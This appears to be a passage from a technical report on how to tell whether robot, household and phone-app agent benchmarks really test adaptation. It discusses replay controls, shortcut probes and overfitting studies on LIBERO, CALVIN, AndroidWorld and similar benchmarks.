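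Random starts can thus lower $F$ while leaving $L$ at its maximum, as a small published set of kitchens can.

A designer could also make a simulated kitchen noisy, for example by having one command in ten do nothing. This would break stored lists and test whether an agent corrects disturbances. It would not test whether the agent notices a fact about the scene, as a branch such as the dirty mug does, because an agent could repeat every failed command until it worked without ever checking whether the mug was dirty.

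### Replaying a demonstration from its own start

The proof that a recording scores as well as the agent that made it assumes that the environment repeats exactly. A physics simulator may not do this, even when the starting scene is the same. *DexArena* (Ping, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the assumption holds for robot hands.

DexArena is a simulated benchmark with 30 short tasks, such as opening a drawer, seating a nut on a bolt and pouring beads. Human operators wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-tracking gloves recorded 4,112 successful demonstrations. Ping and colleagues restored the starting scene of each demonstration and played back the recorded joint movements without feedback. The task succeeded again in 3,222 cases, or 78%. The success rate ranged from 98% for opening and closing things to 65% for insertion and assembly.

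The replays failed because the simulator saves the positions of the hand and the objects but not the internal state of its contact force calculation. A replay therefore starts with slightly different contact forces, and the difference can grow while the fingers are gripping or inserting something. A human operator would see the plug drifting and correct it, but a replay continues with the recorded actions.

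Ping and colleagues ran this test to check their data, and they released only demonstrations that replay successfully. The 78% shows how reliable a recording is when the starting scene is unchanged. It is not an estimate of $F$, because each replay began from the exact start for which a person had found a solution. The six learning methods they tested averaged between 28% and 61% on the same tasks, but from new starting positions, which is harder.

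To measure replay across instances, one would play each demonstration from the starting scenes of the others. Ping and colleagues do not report this test, but we can guess some of the results from their figures. The palm's paths in two demonstrations of the same task are on average 3 to 10 cm apart, depending on the task, and the nut must end up within 5 mm of the bolt's axis, so a recording from another start would probably miss the bolt. In the drawer task, a recording from another start might still succeed, since the task requires moving the drawer 18 cm.

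The 78% figure also helps evaluators interpret such a test. If a recording of an insertion task works only 65% of the time from its own start, a failure from another start may have nothing to do with the new scene, so evaluators need the success rates from both starts.

### Looking once and then replaying

A robot can handle new object positions without continuous feedback if it adjusts its recorded movements before it starts. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) programmed a real robot arm to use this kind of one-look policy.

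The robot stores one or more human demonstrations for each task. Given an instruction and a depth image of the scene, it proceeds as follows:

1. It uses the instruction to find demonstrations of the same kind of action, such as opening a bottle.
2. From these, it picks the one whose object is most similar in shape and position to the object in front of it.
3. It estimates how the object has moved and turned compared with the demonstration.
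4. It moves the gripper to the corresponding position next to the object.
5. It replays the recorded gripper movements without looking again.

Dreczkowski and colleagues taught a robot 1,000 everyday tasks in 17 hours, using one demonstration per task. They tested each task twice, moving the objects, turning them by up to 45 degrees and adding 5 to 20 other items to the scene. The robot succeeded in 78.25% of the trials. On 100 further tasks with objects it had no demonstration for, it succeeded in 68%.

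So $L$ is at least about 78% for the first set of tasks. If a robot that watched throughout scored 75% on them, that score would be no evidence that watching after the start had helped. The tasks are real and somewhat varied, including wiping, stirring, stacking and unzipping a handbag, but each involves a single interaction with one object, and nobody moved the object while the robot was working.

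A smaller experiment compared this method with a neural network that received new observations throughout each task. The replaying robot did better with three demonstrations per task than the network did with 50. Continuous observation gives an agent more information, but the agent has to learn to use it, and 50 demonstrations were apparently too few. Dreczkowski and colleagues expect the network to overtake the replaying robot with more data.

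The robot's failures suggest which tasks need a second look. It succeeded more than 80% of the time at wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, where a small error in position rarely matters. It struggled to push a plug into a socket or hang up a small key, which require millimetre precision. It also did badly with soft materials. Folding fabric requires adjustments as the cloth moves, and putting a book into a backpack requires lifting the flap with the book, which works differently for each backpack.

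However, many failures started with the robot's first look at the scene. An expert reviewed the failed trials and traced 23.9% to a wrong estimate of the object's position, 22.3% to the choice of demonstration and 19.5% to errors in picking out the object from the image. In one typical error, the robot overlooked a kettle's spout and approached the kettle from the wrong side. Another 20.2% occurred in tasks where the robot was already holding an object that sat differently in the gripper than in the demonstration.

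Better perception at the start could therefore raise the score without any feedback during the movement. A robot that kept watching might also have recovered from some of these errors, so the failure rate does not cleanly separate tasks that need one look from tasks that need more, and it probably overstates how many need more.

### Replay when only the parameters change

On a phone, an object's position matters less than the values in the instruction. AndroidWorld is a benchmark of 116 task templates for agents that operate Android apps, such as adding a contact or sending a text message. A random seed sets the details of each instance, such as the contact's name. In *DeltaReplay*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent reuses a recording of another instance of the same template.

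They had a recording with different parameters for 22 of the templates. These are the results for each way of using it:

| Method | Tasks solved, of 22 | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replay the recording unchanged | 2 | 9.1% |
| Always follow recorded steps, with new values filled in | 10 | 45.5% |
| Base agent without a recording | 14 | 63.6% |
| DeltaReplay, the full system | 19 | 86.4% |

The base agent is a language model, Qwen3.8-Flash, that reads the screen and chooses each action. The full system compares each screen with the recording before it acts. If they match and the step contains no old values, such as the previous contact's name, it replays the step. If the step contains an old value, it tries to substitute the new one. Otherwise, the base agent chooses the action.

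The 9.1% is weaker evidence than it seems that AndroidWorld cannot be passed by replay, because much of the failure is trivial. A recording that saves a contact called Anna will save Anna again when the instruction is to save Ben, although an agent could copy the right name from the instruction without observing the app. Low scores for unchanged recordings therefore show that the instances differ, but not that an agent has to observe the app to handle the differences.

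The second row of the table is closer to the control an evaluator would want. Bai and colleagues removed the screen check and the option of falling back on the base agent, so the system always followed its best candidate from the recording. It solved 10 tasks, eight more than replaying the recording unchanged.

This version still locates buttons on the current screen and occasionally uses a model to choose the next recorded step, so a blind list with variables might do worse. But its substitution is crude. It compares the two instructions word by word, so it can't fill in a date that the instruction gives only as "tomorrow". A better program might solve more than 10 tasks, and AndroidWorld's $F$ for these templates, with the values filled in, could be well above 9%.

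The full system replayed 41% of its steps, filled in new values for 15% and left 44% to the base agent, so the 86.4% does not measure replay alone. It shows that a recording can help an agent that checks whether each step still applies. Bai and colleagues ran each task only once, and a language model judged success, agreeing with AndroidWorld's own checkers on 91.5% of the runs they could compare. The lead of five tasks over the base agent is not conclusive on its own. When they added 20 tasks whose instructions exactly matched a recording's, DeltaReplay solved eight tasks that the base agent failed and failed one that the base agent solved, a difference unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.039$).

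An evaluator can also make a recording fail by changing the screen resolution. In *EchoPath*, Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026) recorded computer tasks at 1920 × 1080 and replayed them at 1600 × 900, so that clicks at the old coordinates would miss. Their system stores a picture of each button, searches for it on the new screen and clicks there. The new resolution does not create a branch, because clicking the same buttons in the same order still completes the task. To test whether a benchmark has branches, an evaluator should use a replay control that can target named objects, as every AsgardBench agent can with FIND.

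### Recordings that mislead an agent

Developers often give language-model agents records of earlier successes as text in the prompt, and the agent decides how to use them. An evaluator can also test an agent by giving it a record from a kitchen where the mug was clean, placing it in a kitchen where the mug is dirty, and checking whether it copies the record or washes the mug.

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the outcome of such a check would be easy to misread. Li and colleagues tested agents on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based household benchmark, and gave each agent ten records of successful attempts at similar tasks. With these records, the success rate of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 72.4% to 20.1%, and that of the larger Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.3% to 69.4%.

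The main cause of the lower success rates was wording, not agents blindly following plans for other scenes. The records came from an earlier version of the setup that phrased some commands differently, and the agents copied the old phrasing. When Li and colleagues corrected 19 of 877 lines, the success rates rose to 82.1% and 88.1%. That is about ten points above the rate without records for the smaller model and one point above it for the larger. With new records in the current format, the smaller model reached 79.9%.

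They also checked whether the records were simply too long. Cutting them from about 15,000 tokens to 2,000 without correcting the commands raised the smaller model's score only to 23.1%. The larger model improved more, to 80.6%, so length accounted for part of its loss.

The agents in this experiment copied actions that no longer worked, but the results provide little evidence about whether they would overlook a dirty mug. To test that, an evaluator should first confirm that the agent does well with a record whose format and scene both match, and then change only the mug.

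Bai and colleagues' results suggest that a record's content can also hurt an agent's performance. For 48 AndroidWorld tasks, the only available records were of other tasks in the same app. Adding similar records to the prompt reduced the number of tasks solved from 19 to 12. The same kind of agent had made the records on the same benchmark, so outdated commands probably don't explain the drop. With records of the right template, the same method raised the number of tasks solved from 14 to 17 of 22. DeltaReplay, which can reject a recorded step, solved 20 of the 48 tasks, about as many as the agent without records.

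### A robot policy that cannot read

Controls can also test whether an agent needs its instructions. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in early visual question answering, a program could answer questions beginning "Do you see a" with 87% accuracy by always saying yes, without using the picture or the rest of the question.

Jiang and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in robot benchmarks, mainly LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions. They counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. High scores on LIBERO are widely taken as a sign of general ability, partly because the leading policies are large vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

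Their control, which they call a probe, has about 0.09 billion parameters and consists of an image encoder and a small network that outputs movements. It cannot process text and was not pretrained on large robot datasets. It receives a task number instead of the instruction. Each number has its own set of learned values, so the probe can distinguish task 3 from task 7 without access to either instruction.

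| Benchmark | Probe | Best published result |
|---|---:|---:|
| LIBERO Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, clean scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

On three of LIBERO's four suites, the probe scored within a percentage point of the best published result. On all four, it beat OpenVLA, a well-known model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 53.7% on the Long suite. Jiang and colleagues picked the probe's best training checkpoint using the test suite itself, which inflates its scores slightly but cannot explain results near 100%.

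An agent can therefore do very well on LIBERO without understanding language, as long as it knows which task it faces. The result also shows that a high score does not require a large model or extensive training on robot data. The probe receives camera images and the robot's joint positions at every step, so it could be adjusting its movements throughout, and its score does not show that replay would pass. The result also leaves open whether the task number is necessary. An evaluator could remove the number as well, to test whether the scene alone identifies the task.

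On RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks with generated scenes, the probe by contrast scored 18.8%, far below the best published score of 79.2%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that RoboCasa has no such shortcut. Its greater variety could plausibly explain the low score. The missing language encoder does not explain it, because they trained a separate model for each RoboCasa task, so none needed instructions. They also used a smaller image encoder than on the other benchmarks, so a stronger probe might score higher even without a language encoder.

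Another of their experiments shows how much a control's low score can depend on its training. The probe solved none of the tasks on SimplerEnv, a simulated copy of real robot setups. Jiang and colleagues then trained even smaller policies, with 22 million parameters each, on 120 demonstrations recorded in the test simulator. These policies solved 91 of 96 trials, one fewer than a leading model with 0.9 billion parameters, so the probe's failure did not prove that SimplerEnv requires a large model.

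### Choosing controls

For a benchmark like AsgardBench, an evaluator could choose and run controls in this way:

1. **Name the ability and the input it depends on.** To claim that agents need to see the mug, remove the images. To claim that they need to keep looking, show them only the first image. To claim that they need to read the instruction, replace it with a task number.

2. **Leave everything else in place.** A text-only agent should keep the feedback about failed commands if the other agents get it. A second run without the feedback shows how many points come from trial and error.

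3. **Make the control as strong as possible.** For a replay control, start from recordings of successful agents. Fill in the values from the instruction, refer to objects by name, and try lists with precautions such as washing every mug. Choose the best list for each template on one set of generated kitchens and score it on another, because the best of many lists on the test set will look better than it is.

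4. **Test the control where it ought to work.** Replay each recording from its own start before trying it on others. If it fails there, the cause is the simulator or a mistake in the control, and low scores elsewhere don't yet show that the task needs observation.

5. **Compare results instance by instance.** If the replay control passes a kitchen, an agent's success there is no evidence of adaptation. The useful instances are those that the control fails and at least one observing agent solves. If every agent fails an instance, it may be broken or just too hard.

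AsgardBench still lacks two controls, the always-wash list and an agent that sees only the first image. Testing the list would take little compute, even on hundreds of new kitchens from the generator, because it needs no language model.

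## What happens to trained robot policies when the starting scene changes

The small probe in the previous section nearly matched the best models on LIBERO without using an instruction, but its score doesn't show whether LIBERO's high-scoring policies respond to where objects are. One way to test this is to change the starting scene for a trained policy and watch where the arm goes.

### Why LIBERO's test scenes resemble its training scenes

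LIBERO's designers built the benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot carries what it knows from one task to the next. It has its own procedural generator, which takes instruction templates from accounts of human activities, samples a layout and starting positions to suit each instruction, and writes the goal as a logical formula (*LIBERO*, 2023). The designers used the generator to make 130 standard tasks, according to the dissertation *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025).

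Developers of vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly use 40 of LIBERO's tasks, in four suites of ten. According to *Libra-VLA* (2026), the Spatial suite varies the layout, Object varies the thing to pick up, Goal varies the instruction while the scene stays the same, and tasks in Long combine several steps. A typical task is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. Developers train a policy on demonstrations of each task, 50 per task in *MemoryVLA* (2025), then test it on the same tasks. In the usual test, which *PAIR* (2026) follows, the policy attempts each task 50 times from LIBERO's official starting states.

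Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that this test barely differs from training. The instruction, objects, surroundings and goal are all identical, and only the starting positions vary. They write the difference as

$$d_{\text{TV}}(p_0, p_0') \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \ll 1,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_0'$ are the distributions of starting states in training and testing. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Zhou and colleagues don't calculate $\epsilon$ for LIBERO, but they describe the shifts in position as almost invisible to the eye. A policy could therefore learn roughly where the salad dressing stands and never need to search for it.

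### Moving the salad dressing

Zhou and colleagues changed LIBERO in five ways. They altered the colour, texture or size of objects, moved objects to other parts of the scene, reworded instructions, replaced tasks with others built from familiar objects and actions, and changed the surroundings. They tested OpenVLA and two models from the company Physical Intelligence, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, without retraining them. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the four suites.

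| Change | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97 | 92 | 97 |
| Look of objects | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Wording | 97 | 91 | 96 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 39 | 53 |
| Position of objects | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Task | 0 | 0 | 1 |

(Their 93% for the unchanged OpenVLA on the Long suite is far above the 53.7% that Jiang and colleagues list for it, so they may have tested a later version of the model.)

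The 21% for $\pi_{0.5}$ is an average over tasks with very different success rates. In the Goal suite with moved objects, it succeeded in at least 88% of attempts at four tasks and in none at the other six. For example, it nearly always put the cream cheese in the bowl but never put the bowl on the plate. When almost all 50 attempts at a task end the same way, they provide little more information than five would, so the reliability of the overall result depends much more on the number of tasks (40) than on the number of attempts (2,000).

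How far an object moves matters too. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues increased the displacement gradually. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ stopped succeeding altogether beyond 0.2 units, while $\pi_{0.5}$ kept some success up to about 0.4. They don't define the unit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, give a similar comparison in centimetres, for which they moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to new places in the Goal suite's scene. They recorded how often the gripper first closed on the right object ("reached") as well as how often the whole task succeeded:

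| Policy | Under 20 cm: reached / succeeded | 20–30 cm | Over 30 cm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% / 0% | 2.5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 42.5% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% / 47.5% | 55% / 57.5% | 24% / 6% |

OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved fine-tuning method, solves about 97% of the standard LIBERO tasks, yet it hardly ever reached an object that had moved less than 20 cm. The figures come from 40 attempts at each of the two shorter distances and 100 at the longest, so small differences between them could be due to chance. But $\pi_{0.5}$ clearly found nearby objects and then often failed to complete the task, which suggests that a new position makes grasping and placing harder as well as finding.

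Zhou and colleagues give examples of a robot repeating nearly the same actions after the task changed. When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it put the dressing in the basket as usual. When they removed the target object entirely, the arm followed nearly the same path and made a grasping motion where the object used to be. They don't report how often this happened, so the examples show only that such behaviour occurs.

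### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change. They varied the viewpoint of the main camera, the starting pose of the arm, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the textures of the table and walls, the noise in the images, and the layout of objects. These are their results for six of the models, as percentages of successful attempts:

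| Model | Original | Camera | Arm pose | Wording | Light | Textures | Noise | Layout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
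| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The worst losses came from moving the camera or starting the arm in a different pose. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT kept 59.7% with a second camera on the robot's wrist, but only 16.8% without it.

$\pi_0$ scored 70.4% on LIBERO-Plus's new layouts, but Zhou and colleagues found that it almost never succeeds when objects move in LIBERO-PRO. The two benchmarks change the scene in different ways. LIBERO-Plus's layout changes include scenes with extra objects, and several models did worse only when the target moved. Zhang and colleagues describe LIBERO-PRO as swapping the target with another object. An arm that goes to the usual spot then picks up the wrong object, whereas an arm that is a few centimetres off may still recover. Zhang and colleagues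 ran $\pi_0$ on both benchmarks and found the same contrast, with scores of 7.5% on LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and 76.9% on LIBERO-Plus's layouts.

Fei and colleagues also tested the policies with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, where the scene is enough to identify the task. They report a significant loss only on the Long suite. This is puzzling because the ten tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, so a policy without an instruction can't tell which one to do. In another test, they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

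Fei and colleagues' conclusion that the models tend to ignore instructions completely is too strong, at least for OpenVLA-OFT. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs under 22 kinds of disturbance, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. When they added distracting content to the instruction without changing the scene, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell to almost zero, though it kept about two thirds of its usual rate under the other changes of wording. A model that ignored the instruction would have performed as well as before. OpenVLA-OFT evidently processes the instruction and can be distracted by it, but in a familiar scene it can succeed without it.

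### Are the policies replaying recorded movements?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores on LIBERO to "rote memorization of action sequences and environment layouts". Fei and colleagues write that some models execute a memorised trajectory "instead of relying on visual feedback". If this were literally true, the policies would be following fixed action sequences, and LIBERO would be an example of the problem described at the start of this report.

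Test results count against the idea that trained robot policies simply replay fixed action sequences. Moving the main camera changes the picture but not the movements the task requires, so a robot replaying a recording would keep its score. UniVLA instead fell from 95.2% to 4.3%, and $\pi_0$ from 94.2% to 15.8%. A new background wouldn't affect a recording either, but $\pi_0$ lost more than half its successes in LIBERO-PRO when the background changed.

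Fei and colleagues also replaced every camera image with a black frame, and success dropped to nearly zero. With only the main camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts, using the wrist camera. The policies need the images, but it is harder to tell what they use them for, because black frames never occur in training and could make a network produce meaningless movements. A policy that normally used the images only to recognise the task, then replayed memorised movements, might fail in the same way. A better test would use ordinary images, for example by freezing the first one and checking how far the arm gets, although the frozen image would soon no longer match the arm's reported position.

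Fixed replay is one of three explanations for the failures. A policy could instead use the cameras to correct its movements but still head for the place where the object stood in training. Or it could be bad at handling unfamiliar images, as neural networks often are, in which case the failure might not involve a memorized position. Success rates can't distinguish these explanations, since all three predict failure when the salad dressing moves 30 cm.

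Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, to distinguish the effect of an unfamiliar picture from reliance on a familiar position. An unfamiliar picture might lead the gripper to close anywhere, but a policy that relies on a familiar position should close it there. They tested six VLAs on five tasks from the Object suite, with the target and another object swapped. With five of the models, the gripper closed almost exclusively at the target's old position. $\pi_{0.5}$ usually did the same, but it reached the moved target in 42 of 200 attempts. The swapped scenes also contain the same objects on the same table, so they are much less strange than a black frame. These results are good evidence that the policies rely on familiar positions.

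The position a policy moves to could come from the scene or from the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested which by keeping the scene the same and asking for a different object. Suppose the scene from the milk task also contains butter, and the instruction asks for the butter. A policy that relies on the scene will still go to the milk. A policy that relies on the instruction will go to where the butter stood in the butter demonstrations, whatever is there now. Only a policy that connects the word with the object in the image will go to the butter. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA followed the scene. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST followed the instruction to the remembered spot, as $\pi_{0.5}$ did in most attempts. This helps to explain why some models seem to ignore instructions and others don't, even though they score about the same when nothing has changed.

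For $\pi_{0.5}$, Zhang and colleagues could look inside the network. The instruction can affect its movements in two ways. It can first direct the model's attention to parts of the image, which then guide the arm, or it can influence the arm directly. They blocked one route at a time in 200 attempts with swapped objects, using a stricter count by which the normal model reached the target 29 times. With the route through the image blocked, it never did. With the direct route blocked, it reached the target 64 times. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route cost it just one reach in 200. The model therefore does locate the moved object to some extent, but a learned link between the object's name and its usual place often overrides what it sees. In training the two always agreed, so nothing taught the model which to trust. (Zhang and colleagues used this result to build a correction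 that improves scores on moved objects.)

This also helps explain the results by distance. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the part of the network that produces movements attended closely to the target when the gripper was near it, and less as the distance grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that vision refines a movement already under way but seldom redirects it. If so, these policies move towards a remembered place and use vision mainly once they are close, which is almost the reverse of Dreczkowski and colleagues' one-look robot, which located the object first and then moved without looking. This closed-loop behaviour copes with a bottle that is 5 cm out of place, but it isn't the same as locating the bottle.

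### Staying within the training range

Jiang and colleagues raise a different objection to both benchmarks. The changed scenes fall outside the range of the policies' training data, so a lower score doesn't show that developers have tuned the policies too closely to LIBERO. The policies may only generalise weakly. To test for such tuning, Jiang and colleagues changed the starting scenes of several benchmarks but stayed within the range of the training data.

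Their clearest result comes from CALVIN, in which a robot arm works at a table with blocks, a drawer and other objects. In its most common version, a policy trains on three tables and is tested on a fourth with 1,000 chains of five tasks. Its score is the average number of tasks it completes per chain. The blocks can start anywhere within a certain range during training, but always start in the same poses in the official test. Jiang and colleagues drew new test poses from the training range and changed nothing else.

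| Policy | Tasks completed, official poses | New poses | Loss | Full chains, official poses | New poses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

All the losses are much too large to be due to chance. For X-VLA, the 95% range for the loss is 0.89 to 1.16 tasks. The losses are still much smaller than the collapse in LIBERO-PRO. A chain ends at the first failure, so small drops in success on each task add up. If X-VLA were equally likely to succeed at every task, independently of the others, its full-chain results would correspond to a fall in per-task success from about 93% to 86%.

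Jiang and colleagues note that later policies lose more and treat the losses as a sign of overfitting to CALVIN's narrow test. But the losses are similar as a share of the original score: 25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo. Similar proportional losses would also appear if the official block poses were easier than average, for example because no block sits in an awkward corner. The experiment shows that CALVIN's official score overstates how well these policies handle the blocks in general. Testing a policy whose developers had never seen the official poses could help show whether tuning to those poses caused the losses. If that policy also lost a quarter of its score, easier poses would be the likelier cause.

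On SimplerEnv, Jiang and colleagues used a task in which the robot stacks a green cube on a yellow one. The official test has only 24 starting states. They reran it 12 times for each of four policies and then made one change at a time, with 288 attempts per change:

| Test | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | X-VLA | Dexbotic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Official | 20.8% | 25.3% | 59.7% | 44.8% |
| Colours reversed in the instruction | 9.7% | 16.0% | 53.1% | 47.6% |
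| Cubes start on supporting blocks | 22.2% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 27.4% |
| New cube positions and arm pose | 10.8% | 16.0% | 55.6% | 38.9% |

New positions clearly hurt the two weaker policies, but X-VLA and Dexbotic lost so little that the drop could be chance. X-VLA and Dexbotic did much worse when the cubes started on top of other blocks. SimplerEnv's single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, so Jiang and colleagues suggest that the policies may act as if every cube sits on the table.

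The claim that these changes stay inside the training data is weaker for SimplerEnv than for CALVIN. SimplerEnv policies usually train on videos of a real robot, and the reversed instruction appears in 30 of 53,192 demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues point out that the official instruction is nearly as rare, appearing in 41. The comparison between the two instructions is therefore fair, but the policies had little practice with either.

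Jiang and colleagues tested three policies on LIBERO using new starting states drawn from the same generator that made the official ones, with 10,000 attempts per policy. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ went from 97.6% on the official states to 97.4% on the new ones. The other two policies' rates also changed by less than a percentage point, one down and one up, and all three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

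### Fitting a sample and fitting a distribution

The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ scores 97% on fresh LIBERO scenes but 21% on LIBERO-PRO scenes with moved objects. These results are compatible because the two evaluations test for different kinds of overfitting.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish sample overfitting from distribution overfitting. Suppose a generator always places a mug within 2 cm of a mark on the counter, and an evaluator publishes 50 scenes from it. A policy has overfit the sample if it does well on those 50 scenes but worse on another 50 from the same generator. It has overfit the distribution if it does well on new scenes from this generator but fails when the mug is at the other end of the counter.

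The expected score $R(\pi)$ from the beginning of this report makes the difference exact. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the published scenes, $p$ the distribution they came from and $q$ a wider distribution that better represents the situations we care about. The two kinds of overfitting then appear as the gaps

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi, c_i) - \sum_c p(c)R(\pi,c) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_c p(c)R(\pi,c) - \sum_c q(c)R(\pi,c).$$

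LIBERO's sample gap, measured by redrawing its starting states, is close to zero. CALVIN's is also small. When Jiang and colleagues drew new chains of tasks from its official generator, none of the three policies lost more than 0.11 tasks. The distribution gap, measured by drawing new block poses with the training range as $q$, was at least five to ten times larger than the sample gap.

A small sample gap therefore can't show that a policy adapts. If a generator varies scenes only slightly, its fresh scenes will resemble the old ones however many seeds an evaluator tries. LIBERO's fresh scenes don't rule out replay either. If the shifts are as slight as Zhou and colleagues say, one recorded movement might work from every starting scene. Playing each LIBERO demonstration back from the starting states of the others would test this, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report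 doing so.

A large distribution gap also needs interpretation, because its size depends on the choice of $q$. For CALVIN, Jiang and colleagues chose the training range because a policy can fairly be expected to handle what it has practised. LIBERO's demonstrations come from scenes as narrow as its tests, so any wider $q$ has to leave the training range, as it did for Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues' objection to reading a high LIBERO score as evidence of general skill still stands, and Jiang and colleagues cite LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus to support the same point. But the near-zero scores don't show that the policies' developers did anything wrong, or that the policies would fail at moved objects if their training had included some.

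### A lid that may already be open

Most of the changes so far don't change the steps of the task. The robot must pick up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, wherever the dressing starts. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes trials on a real robot arm in which the starting state does change the steps, as the dirty plate does in AsgardBench. The robot is instructed to put an object into a container, and if the lid is closed, it has to open the lid first.

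They compared three policies. One was OpenVLA-OFT with only the goal as its instruction. Another was the same model with a written list of steps. The third, their own iSTAR, works out a description of the current step inside the network before it chooses a movement. Each policy had ten trials from each starting state, and the table gives the number of successes:

| Task | Lid at the start | Goal only | List of steps | iSTAR |
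|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Put an object in the container | Closed | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Put an object in the container | Open | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Stack two objects and put both in | Closed | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stack two objects and put both in | Open | 6 | 6 | 8 |

A policy that never opened the lid would score zero whenever it was closed. The goal-only policy succeeded in six of ten trials with the lid closed and eight of ten with it open, so it either responded to whether the lid was open or made the opening movement every time and still succeeded when the movement was unnecessary. Hou and colleagues observed attempts to open an open lid, and they write that the two OpenVLA-OFT policies "frequently fail" to skip this step. In the simpler task, though, both policies earned 24 of the 30 points for dealing correctly with an open lid, which is about what two failures in ten trials would give. They also did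 at least as well with the lid open as with it closed in both tasks, but much of that difference could simply be because opening a lid is an extra step that can fail.

Ten trials are too few to draw firm conclusions from. A policy that succeeds eight times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Even the widest gap in the table, three successes against seven, would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the two policies were equally good. The training data for the simpler task also included 30 demonstrations with the lid closed and 30 with it open, so the robot had practised both branches and only had to pick between them.

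All three policies planned 25 small movements at a time, about one second's worth, and carried them all out before using the cameras again. A lid that was open at the start stays open, so a look every second is often enough to choose the right branch. It wasn't always enough for iSTAR, which in one failure shown by Hou and colleagues tried to open a container that was already open.

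## How a varied benchmark can still be overfitted

The robot arm that coped with both open and closed lids was trained on 30 demonstrations of each. Such training is normal, but it makes a good score harder to interpret. Replaying a fixed action sequence fails when tasks vary, but developers can still fit an agent to the kinds of variation in the benchmark, sometimes unintentionally.

### Training on too few levels

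An agent that trains on a few generated levels can memorize what worked on each one, which is easier than finding a rule that works on all levels.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this overfitting with simple versions of arcade games. In its version of Zelda, the player has to fetch a key and leave through a door without being killed. Agents trained on one human-designed level scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level, but between −0.58 and 0.07 on the other four. A random agent did better on three of those four. Agents trained on four levels scored high on all four but only 1.91 on the fifth.

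Justesen and colleagues then generated a new level for every training episode. After the same amount of training, these agents scored 3.56 on unseen levels at the generator's hardest setting, where the maximum was 6.87. The agents trained on a single human-designed level scored 0.51 or less at that setting.

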